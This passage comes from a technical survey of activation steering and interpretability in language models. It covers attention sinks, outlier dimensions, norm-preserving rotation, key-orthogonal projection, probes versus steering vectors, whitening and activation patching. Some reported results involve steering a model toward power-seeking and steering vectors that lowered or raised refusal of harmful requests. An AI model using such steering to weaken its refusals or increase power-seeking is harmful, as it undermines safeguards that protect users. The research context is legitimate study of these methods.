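
Tokens far below the boundary get a large push, and tokens just below it get a small one. An outlier can still interfere through ρ, because a weight of 0.01 on a coordinate of 1,000 adds 10 to the dot product.

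### Steering at attention sinks

The rules in the table differ most at the first token. Omitting the beginning-of-sequence marker doesn't fix this, because almost any token in that position can develop a massive activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found this in nearly all the models it tested. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt.

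In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much this position distorts norm statistics by computing the norm's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) three-quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
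| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from pooling attention sinks with ordinary tokens. If one token has a norm of 1,002 and the other 99 have norms of 64, the coefficient of variation is 127%. Gemma's norms also vary widely at the last prompt token, and Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the model's extra normalization after each block is the cause.

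*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) likewise found that norms vary little at the last token. From the fourth layer onward, the coefficient of variation was at most 8.5% in its four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight. In most models, a fixed push and one scaled to the token's own norm are therefore nearly the same at that position, and the choice between them matters mainly for edits that include the sink.

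Such edits could disturb the sink itself. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a Llama-based speech recognition model, rotating the hidden states of two mid-sequence sink tokens toward the nearest ordinary token removed the sinks and their massive activations. Rotating an ordinary token toward the beginning-of-sequence marker created a sink and a massive activation. These rotations were toward other tokens' hidden states, so rotating toward a steering vector might have less effect. Still, rotating the example's first token to a cosine of 0.7 with the vector would cut its outlier from 1,000 to 714, while a fixed push of 6.4 would leave it unchanged.

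How strongly a researcher can steer a model also depends on which tokens they edit. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the multiplier at which most outputs became incoherent. In a Llama model, it was 80 for the last prompt token, 80 for all output tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for all tokens. The number of edited tokens can't be the whole explanation, because steering every output token had the same threshold as steering one prompt token. Damage to the sink is a possible explanation but not an obvious one, since a fixed push barely moves a token that already has a massive activation. The push would have more effect in a layer before that activation forms.

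A simple precaution is to steer only a short span of tokens, starting at the final prompt token, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) did in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Across four models and five tasks, editing even one token often kept much of the intended effect and preserved general abilities better than steering throughout generation. Their explanation, which doesn't involve outliers, is that later tokens attend to the edited one, so its influence persists. Under some conditions, a strong push at one position can replace weaker pushes at several.

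### Separating angle from norm

Rotation methods assume that a hidden state's direction carries the concept and its length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained one linear probe on the hidden states, one on the same states scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone.

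Scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on movie reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was 88.5% before scaling and 88.4% after. Probes given only the norm scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The norm-only result is more informative. If the probes used the last prompt token, as the steering vectors did, the norm varied by only 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models, so scaling divided every state by nearly the same number and could hardly have hurt a probe. Gemma is a stricter test because its norms vary by about half their mean, and the probe kept its accuracy there too. These results don't show that the outlier coordinates are harmless, because scaling a vector to length 1 preserves each coordinate's share of it.

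Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also concludes from 18 models that direction rather than magnitude drives behavior. RMSNorm makes this likely, because doubling a whole hidden state leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

It would seem to follow that a steered state should keep its original norm. To find out, Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with an addition matched to reach the same target cosine. For each token, the matched strength is

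α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The two edited states point in the same direction, but addition makes the state longer by a factor of √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²). Starting from a cosine of zero, the increase is 5% for a target of 0.3 and 40% for a target of 0.7. At high targets, the longer states usually gave much lower perplexity and better MMLU scores.

The researchers then rotated to a fixed cosine and multiplied the result by a factor β. The table compares β = 1, which preserves the norm, with β = 1.2. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task change is in percentage points.

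| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task change, norm kept | Task change, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Strict norm preservation is therefore not always the most stable choice. But relaxing it helps most at a target of 0.7, where the model is ruined either way. A target of 0.3 achieves most of the available task gain with far less damage, and preserving the norm makes almost no difference there. The experiments also tested steering at only one depth per model.

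Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for information other than the concept. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because multiplying the whole state by 1.2 doesn't change the concept's share of it, and RMSNorm gives the next layer the same input either way. A simpler explanation is that the next layer adds the same output in both cases, which changes the direction of a longer vector less. The larger norm would then weaken the effect of later layers' responses to an unusual input.

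Two methods that both preserve the norm can still have different effects. At high strengths, rotating every token by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the norm, even with the average cosine matched. This may be partly because rotation turns the first token as much as the others, while in the worked example adding a fixed vector turns it much less. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unedited would test this explanation.

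### Attention drawn away from important tokens

Even a well-scaled push can damage a model by changing which tokens it attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in *query-space steering*, which adds a vector inside attention instead of to the residual stream. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each available token. The dot products, divided by √d for vectors of d coordinates, determine the attention weights. Adding λr to the query changes token j's score by

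λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

Adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Attention shifts between tokens a and b according to r · (kₐ − k_b).

For each attention head, Luo and colleagues defined the focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. Fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens were enough. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the others, and stronger steering moved more. On math problems, some steered answers contained the false claim that a price was missing from the question.

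Blocking every change in attention was not a solution. When the researchers removed from r the directions behind just 20% of the variance in the keys, most of the steering effect vanished. Their method, *steering via key-orthogonal projections* (SKOP), blocks only shifts between focus tokens and the rest. It collects the differences kₐ − k_b between the two groups on ordinary tasks, finds the few directions U that hold 90% of their squared size, and removes those from the steering vector:

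r′ = r − UUᵀr

It does this only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the focus tokens most. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Higher is better for all the scores, including power-seeking, because the steering aimed to produce that behavior.

| Method | Truthfulness | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Science questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 1.83 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
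| Residual-stream addition | 76.8 | 2.49 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Query-space steering | 66.1 | 2.55 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all the effect of query-space steering and most of the model's other abilities. The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose strengths that maximized steering and applied the residual-stream vector at every layer. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, its accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query-space steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

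Luo and colleagues do not tie the harm to outlier coordinates, but attention sinks may be involved, because a token that receives much of the attention will usually count as a focus token. Luo and colleagues also found that the average key difference is one of the dominant directions, which would be expected if the same distinctive token appeared repeatedly in the focus set. Part of what SKOP protects could therefore be the sink, and they could check this by leaving the first token out of the focus set.

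The method may not transfer to ordinary steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream and so changes queries, keys, values and the feed-forward network together. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors added to the residual stream act mostly through values and feed-forward networks and hardly at all through queries or keys.

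### Removing the sharpest directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, locate the harm in a small part of the steering vector itself. They define a loss L that is low when the steered model gives high probability to a suitable first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then estimate the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are *sharp* directions, along which a small change in the vector produces a large and erratic change in behavior. The correction removes the 15 sharpest, e₁ to e₁₅:

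v′ = v − Σᵢ (eᵢ · v) eᵢ

The correction removes 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, so v′ has a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with v and is less than 3% shorter. Despite this small change, the corrected vector outperformed the original in all 25 conditions, across three tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector, meant to increase refusals, lowered the rate to between 36 and 44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected vector raised it to between 88 and 98%.

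Azizi and colleagues also argue that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the vector's effect on next-word probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B, because steering with the sharp part alone changed those probabilities as much as the full vector did. But they first stretched the sharp part to the full vector's length. The sharp part holds 2.6% of the vector's squared length, so stretching made it about six times longer than in the original vector. The better evidence is that removing the sharp part cut the change in probabilities by a factor of three to four.

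They don't tie the sharp directions to outlier coordinates either, and one of their checks is evidence against a link. For sentiment steering at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 leading principal components of the hidden states. An outlier should show up among those components, because a single coordinate can hold more than half the variance in this model. But the average cosine between the two sets was 0.077, about what two random sets would give. Removing the principal components instead of the sharp directions made the steering worse.

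RMSNorm offers a reason for the mismatch. With all gains equal to 1, a small step along a direction e changes the normalized vector in proportion to

√(1 − cos²(e, h))

In the worked example, the hidden state points almost exactly along its outlier coordinate. A step along that coordinate changes the next layer's input about 16 times less than an equal step along an ordinary one, so steps in the outlier direction should have unusually little effect. But the check covered only one task at one layer and did not examine coordinates individually.

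## Linear probes, whitening, and why the best probe is not the best steering vector

A linear probe and a steering vector are both directions in the space of hidden states, so researchers often find a direction for one purpose and use it for the other. But a probe's score is the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, so a good probe must give little weight to coordinates that vary widely for unrelated reasons and would add noise to the score. Steering only adds a vector to the hidden state, so this variation does not directly harm it. In a model with an outlier dimension, a direction can therefore be nearly useless for detecting a concept and still work as a steering vector for it.

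### How scale affects a trained probe

In principle, the scale of a coordinate does not affect a probe, because multiplying the coordinate by 1,000 and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves every score w · h + b unchanged. Scale matters in practice because of how researchers train probes.

Most linear probes are trained with a penalty on the squared weights, λ‖w‖², to limit overfitting. Suppose an outlier coordinate varies by about 1,000 and an ordinary one by about 1. To move the score by 1, the outlier needs a weight of 0.001 and the ordinary coordinate a weight of 1, so the penalty for using the outlier is a million times smaller. The probe then relies on the outlier even if the ordinary coordinate predicts the concept better. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the mean difference, which ignores variance.

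Outliers also make the probe harder to train. The curvature of the loss along each weight grows with the average square of the coordinate it multiplies. In plain gradient descent, a step size that is stable for the outlier's weight is therefore about a million times too small for the others, and training may end before those weights have moved far. Adam avoids most of this problem by using a separate step size for each weight, but a typical step of 0.001 in the outlier's weight still changes the score by about 1.

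Standardization gives all coordinates the same variance, which fixes both problems. It also removes any large constant value, which would otherwise act as a second copy of the constant b.

*DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model with 7 billion parameters, gives similar advice. A few coordinates of the model's hidden states are exceptionally large across images and across patches of the same image, and they grow with depth. The final LayerNorm learned to scale them down, so the paper recommends applying it to last-layer states before using them for other tasks. Applying it to earlier layers lowered performance on some tasks, probably because its gains fit only the last layer. For those layers, the researchers used *batch normalization*, which standardizes each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. LayerNorm's division alone would not have helped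 at the last layer or earlier ones, because it scales all of a token's coordinates by the same factor.

Penalizing the outlier coordinates while training DINOv3 made the model worse, but removing them from the finished model made no significant difference. A probe on its hidden states should therefore work almost as well without them.

Dividing each token's hidden state by its own standard deviation is a different correction, and it may be unnecessary for a probe. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 with a probe that reconstructs a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its words. They point out that a probe can learn LayerNorm's centering and gains, which are the same for every token, while the division varies from token to token. The best probe recovered 77.6% of the links in the trees from raw hidden states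 and 77.4% from normalized ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the norms grow sharply.

### The discriminant direction

The best probe has an exact formula if "best" means separating the class averages as widely as possible relative to the spread within each class. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the mean difference and Σ the *within-class covariance*, which measures how hidden states vary around their own class average. The quantity to maximize is

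J(w) = (w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

This is the square of the discriminability index d′ that Braun used to predict which steering vectors would fail. Setting its gradient to zero gives

(wᵀΣw) δ = (w · δ) Σw

Both brackets are plain numbers, so Σw must be a multiple of δ. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives *Fisher's linear discriminant*:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and 100 examples per class, chance error in an outlier with a standard deviation of 100 reduced d′ to 0.07 on new data. Dividing by the true variances shrinks the outlier's weight by a factor of 10,000 and raises d′ to about 7.4.

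If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the linear discriminant. Braun notes that this discriminant coincides with the mean difference when the variance is the same in every direction. The gap between the two directions therefore depends on how unequal the variances are, and an outlier dimension makes them very unequal.

### Whitening changes a probe but not a push

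Whitening is another route to the discriminant. It replaces h with z = Σ^(−1/2)h, so the mean difference becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ. Using this as a probe on whitened states gives

(Σ^(−1/2)δ) · z = (Σ⁻¹δ) · h

This is the discriminant's score on the original hidden state. One might expect whitening to improve a steering vector in the same way, but it doesn't. Adding the whitened difference to z and then undoing the whitening gives

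h′ = Σ^(1/2)(z + αΣ^(−1/2)δ) = h + αδ

The result is ordinary steering with the original mean difference. The same cancellation happens for any invertible linear change of coordinates, including standardization. Scaling the whitened vector to length 1 changes only the steering strength.

Suppose an outlier coordinate has a variance of 10,000, an ordinary one has a variance of 1, and the mean difference is 1 in both. The discriminant then has a weight of 0.0001 on the outlier and 1 on the ordinary coordinate, while mapping the mean difference back from whitened space still gives a push of 1 in both. Adding the discriminant itself to the hidden state would push it almost entirely along the ordinary coordinate. Whether that steers better has to be tested experimentally.

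Whitening changes measurements that rely on cosines or distances. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows this in image classifiers by changing the coordinates of a hidden layer without changing the function the network computes. Cosines and nearest neighbors changed, and changed more when the transformation stretched some directions much more than others.

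Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, used whitening to compare two kinds of hallucination in GPT-2-small, where 16 of 768 principal components held 98% of the variance. One kind followed prompts with misleading ambiguous words, and the other followed prompts about things that don't exist. Before whitening, hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.993 with the nearest cluster center, which left little room for differences. After whitening, this similarity was higher for the ambiguous prompts in all 20 runs, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8 after correction for multiple tests.

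Another whitened measure separated the groups more convincingly, but only when there were few prompts. The difference was significant in 90% of runs with 15 prompts of each kind, but in only 5% with 30. Korun traced the false result to the 16 leading components, so the choice of prompts probably caused it, rather than noise amplified by whitening.

### When the choice of geometry does affect a push

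The cancellation fails if a nonlinear step comes between whitening and its reversal. The random-projection method of Pham and colleagues applies a nonlinear function to the transformed coordinates before taking the mean difference, so the change it makes depends on the hidden state and is no longer a fixed multiple of δ.

A simpler nonlinear step is to divide each paired difference by its length before adding them, as in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). The result depends on how one measures length. Suppose two pairs have differences of (100, 1) and (0, 1), where the first coordinate is the outlier and the coordinates have variances of 10,000 and 1. The plain average is (50, 1). Dividing by ordinary lengths before adding gives about (1, 1), because this shrinks the first difference about a hundredfold. Dividing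 by lengths measured after whitening gives about (71, 1.7), which is nearly all outlier, so in this example whitening undoes the reduction in the outlier's influence that ordinary lengths give.

The paper itself compares ordinary length with a length based on the *causal inner product* of Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). Their geometry uses the model's vocabulary instead of its hidden states. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector γ, and its dot product with the final hidden state is the token's score as the next word. With Cov(γ) as the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary, the length of a hidden-state difference u is

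√(uᵀ Cov(γ) u)

If we ignore the final normalization, adding u to the hidden state changes each token's score by γ · u. The formula gives the standard deviation of that change across the vocabulary, so u is long if it raises some tokens' scores much more than others. An outlier coordinate contributes much to this length only if the output layer gives it substantial weight, however much the coordinate varies from text to text.

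Park, Choe and Veitch also use this geometry to convert between reading and steering. They get the steering vector by multiplying the probe direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the token vectors, so the two directions differ here as well unless the token vectors spread equally in all directions. Their account concerns the final hidden state, so it doesn't settle which direction steers best in the middle layers, where most steering happens.

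### Probing and steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by moving gradually from the discriminant to the mean difference. The discriminant itself was out of reach, because they had fewer examples than coordinates and the covariance matrix had no inverse. They used *ridge regularization*, which adds a constant λ to every variance:

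w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula multiplies the mean difference's component along each principal direction of Σ by 1/(e + λ), where e is the variance in that direction. If λ is much larger than every variance, all components get nearly the same factor, so the result is nearly proportional to the mean difference. A smaller λ corrects more strongly for variance. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. They tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ and also tried the mean difference itself.

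The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with probing and steering at a layer a little before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. The score for probes was *AUROC*, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

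A direction can look effective only because it disturbs the model more. To rule this out, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in next-word probabilities (Kullback–Leibler divergence) on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For the Llama and Qwen models, they set this level to the side effect of adding the mean difference at 10% of the hidden state's norm. In Gemma, where the norm was about 40,000, 10% caused about 100 times the intended side effect, so they used 1%.

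In the table, steering effects are multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "best direction" is the one that steered best on half of the held-out data, and its score comes from the other half.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | λ for best probing | λ for best steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
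| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

Probing worked best near λ = τ in every case, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model and found the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of those. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

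A direction between the two ends steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this gain depended on the texts used. The probing texts included up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both probing and steering, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for probing and steering still differed in all six cases.

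Part of the reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose one asks how hidden states differ, on average, when the discriminant's score is higher. The answer is the full covariance of the hidden states times w. If a fraction π of the examples have the concept, the full covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹δ gives

(1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

This is a multiple of the mean difference. The discriminant is the best filter for detecting the concept, but the hidden states move along δ.

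Sadeghi and Becker turned this into a prediction by assuming that a push affects behavior only through its component along δ. For small λ, the directions had cosines of just 0.25 to 0.46 with δ and could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect. The prediction correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 or higher in all six cases, though it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

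The best probe and the best steering vector differed less for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question. On questions where the model was wrong and unsure, steering with the best probe increased "I don't know" answers 73 to 100% as much as steering with the mean difference did. A probe can therefore be a reasonable steering vector for some concepts. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in probabilities rather than in the model's final answers.

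The difference between reading and pushing also matters when researchers carry a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' hidden states on neutral text. A push goes through the map M from model A to model B, while a probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map:

push: δ_B = M_(A→B) δ_A

probe: w_B = M_(B→A)ᵀ w_A

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of that model's steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Using the push formula for a probe was especially damaging in Gemma, where the probe kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC, compared with at least 86% under the correct formula.

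### What one outlier does to the ridge

Sadeghi and Becker do not mention outlier dimensions, but their formula implies that one could strongly affect the results. The calculation here is an inference from the formula, not a measurement. Take one coordinate with a variance of 1,000,000 and 4,095 with a variance of 1. The average variance is

τ = (1,000,000 + 4,095) / 4,096 ≈ 245

At λ = τ, the ridge divides the outlier's part of the mean difference by about 1,000,245 and every other part by 246. This nearly eliminates the outlier and leaves the remaining coordinates in their original proportions. Even if the ordinary variances ranged from 0.1 to 10, their divisors would differ by only 4%, compared with a hundredfold under full whitening. In a model without the outlier, τ would be about 1, and the divisors for the same range of variances would differ tenfold. Setting λ = τ can therefore partially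 whiten the activations in one model but do little more than remove an outlier in another.

Suppose the mean difference has a true component of length 3 in the ordinary coordinates and a chance error of 3 in the outlier dimension. The table shows how well each direction would separate new examples, assuming normal distributions, and how much of a length-1 push in that direction would go along the concept.

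| Direction | Outlier part, relative to the rest | AUROC as a probe | Push along the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | 0.0001% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| λ = τ | 0.025% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| λ = 10τ | 0.24% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| λ = 100τ | 2.4% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Even a small weight on the outlier coordinate ruins the probe, because the probe multiplies that weight by the coordinate's value, which has a standard deviation of 1,000. Steering adds the vector without this multiplication, so it keeps 71% of its strength along the concept direction even when the vector's outlier component is as large as its concept component.

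Gemma's results look much like this. Its mean differences barely worked as probes, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet they steered the model. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the mean differences contain a large component that neither predicts the concept nor changes behavior. Sentiment vectors carried over from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but still produced 72% and 70% of its effect, as one would expect if most of the length of Gemma's vector were irrelevant. An outlier dimension is a plausible source of the irrelevant component, since a single coordinate dominated the negation directions that other researchers extracted from Gemma 3 models.

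The outlier can't explain the main result. In the example, the direction at λ = τ steers as well as any other, but for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, that direction had only 21 to 25% of the mean difference's effect. In those cases, the ridge must be altering many directions that matter for steering. Repeating the experiment without the highest-variance coordinates would show how much of the gap remains in each model.

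### A case where the discriminant steers better

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute noise in the mean difference to outlier dimensions. Their method, DynaSteer, replaces the mean difference with the discriminant to steer a model's step-by-step reasoning toward correct answers.

To build the vectors, they paused the model after sentences where it was uncertain about the next words and let it finish the solution ten times. They kept the internal state if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then grouped these examples by reasoning pattern and computed a discriminant for each group, using a form of ridge regularization to make the covariance invertible.

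DynaSteer also uses the discriminant to decide how hard to push. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores w · h on correct examples, the strength is

η = α · tanh(max(0, (m − w · h) / s))

A state that scores at or above the average for correct answers gets no push, and one far below it gets nearly the full strength α. When the mean difference replaced w, the push on states leading to correct answers was still 39% as strong as the push on states leading to wrong ones, which risks spoiling good solutions. The discriminant reduced this overlap.

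On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 69.2% without steering, 72.6% with the mean difference and 74.8% with the discriminant. The discriminant's 2.2-point lead over the mean difference is 11 problems. It also led on the other four benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. The advantage is consistent, but Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for that one small model.

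The result contradicts Sadeghi and Becker less directly than it seems to. Replacing the discriminant changed both the steering vector and the score that sets its strength. Computing that score is a probing task, and the better score could account for the whole gain. The replacement may also have changed the size of the push, because DynaSteer adds the vector at its natural length, which depends on whether it has been multiplied by an inverse covariance. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for size by holding the side effect equal.

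DynaSteer also edits the outputs of selected attention heads before they enter the residual stream. These outputs have far fewer coordinates, so their covariance is easier to estimate, and they may not share the residual stream's outlier dimensions. The benchmark gain alone therefore can't confirm that outliers caused the noise, because the discriminant would also correct for ordinary correlated variation. One could instead use the discriminant only to set the steering strength and steer along the mean difference. The algebra of whitening gives some reason to expect this to work well.

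## Activation patching when a few coordinates set the scale

Unlike steering, activation patching inserts only values that the model produced in another run. But when a researcher copies only part of a hidden state, RMSNorm divides the copied and original parts by the same number, which a single oversized coordinate can determine.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a standard example. GPT-2-small reads "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and predicts "Mary". The model finds the answer partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. To locate that signal, a researcher needs a second prompt that starts with "John and Mary", and then takes these steps:

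1. Run the model on the second prompt (run B) and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the first prompt (run A) and record the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
3. Repeat run A, replacing one internal value with the value saved from run B.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one.

Copying the position signal should push the model toward "John". Before patching, the logit difference averages about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name.

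Copying a token's whole hidden state keeps its content and scale together. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying this state from run B at the last token, after the last layer, gives exactly run B's output, because the remaining steps depend only on that state. An outlier therefore can't distort this patch, but problems arise when researchers patch individual coordinates or directions.

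### Content from one run, scale from another

Let c be the ordinary coordinates of a hidden state and M an outlier much larger than all of them together. With all gains equal to 1, the next layer receives the ordinary coordinates as roughly √n · c / M. The two possible partial patches then give

outlier only: √n · c_A / M_B

everything except the outlier: √n · c_B / M_A

Suppose the earlier hidden state, with 4,095 coordinates of size 1, has an outlier of 1,000 in run A and 500 in run B. One ordinary coordinate carries the signal of interest, which is 1 in run A and 3 in run B. Patching only the outlier or only the signal coordinate from one run into the other produces a hidden state that matches neither run.

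| Copied from run B | Signal before RMSNorm | Divisor | Signal after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 15.7 | 0.064 |
| Outlier only | 1 | 7.9 | 0.127 |
| Everything except the outlier | 3 | 15.7 | 0.192 |
| Whole hidden state | 3 | 7.9 | 0.381 |

Copying only the outlier coordinate doubles the signal, so that coordinate appears to carry the content. Copying all the other coordinates delivers run B's content at half its normal strength, so the coordinates that do carry it look less important than they are.

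The size of the distortion depends on how much the outlier differs between runs. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation would typically differ by only about 8% between two runs at the token that carries it. Sun and colleagues also found that setting it to its average did no harm. Copying a massive activation between matching tokens should therefore do almost nothing in that model.

Mismatched tokens are a bigger problem. If the first period in one prompt lines up with an ordinary word in the other, one state has a massive activation and the other doesn't. With the LLaMA2-7B figures, the divisors could then differ by a factor of about 200. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes a similar pattern in GPT-2, where LayerNorm's divisor varies little between runs except at the first token and at end-of-text markers.

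### How much rescaling matters in real interventions

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured rescaling after removing a whole attention head. They held the outputs of all later components fixed but let the LayerNorm divisor change. Letting the divisor change recovered a significant part of the logit difference that was lost when it was also held fixed. Removing the head had shortened the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm amplified what remained.

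The same effect distorts gradient-based estimates of a component's importance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that these estimates are too low because ordinary gradients include this compensation, and corrects them by treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients.

Other experiments suggest that rescaling is often a minor factor. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed one or two neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict and measured how later neurons compensated. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of a patch without running it. The estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2-small without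 LayerNorm.

These results don't settle the question for outliers, because changing one ordinary neuron barely alters the length of a hidden state and so causes little rescaling to detect. Changing an outlier can alter almost the entire length.

### Holding rogue dimensions at their average values

The closest test of the outliers' effect on other coordinates comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They predicted the average hidden state of each of a model's 1,000 most frequent tokens, layer by layer, starting from the input embeddings and using averaged attention patterns and the model's own feed-forward networks. The prediction doesn't use the true hidden states along the way, so errors carry over from layer to layer.

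Adler and colleagues call an outlier a rogue dimension. An error in one changes the predicted divisor, and therefore every other coordinate at the next step. To remove this coupling, they "pinned" the outliers to their average values over a text corpus. They pinned a coordinate if, at any layer, its root mean square over the tokens' average states exceeded 15 times the layer's median. The table gives the cosine similarity between predicted and true averages at the final layer, after subtracting the mean over all tokens.

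| Model | Coordinates pinned | Cosine without pinning | Cosine with pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
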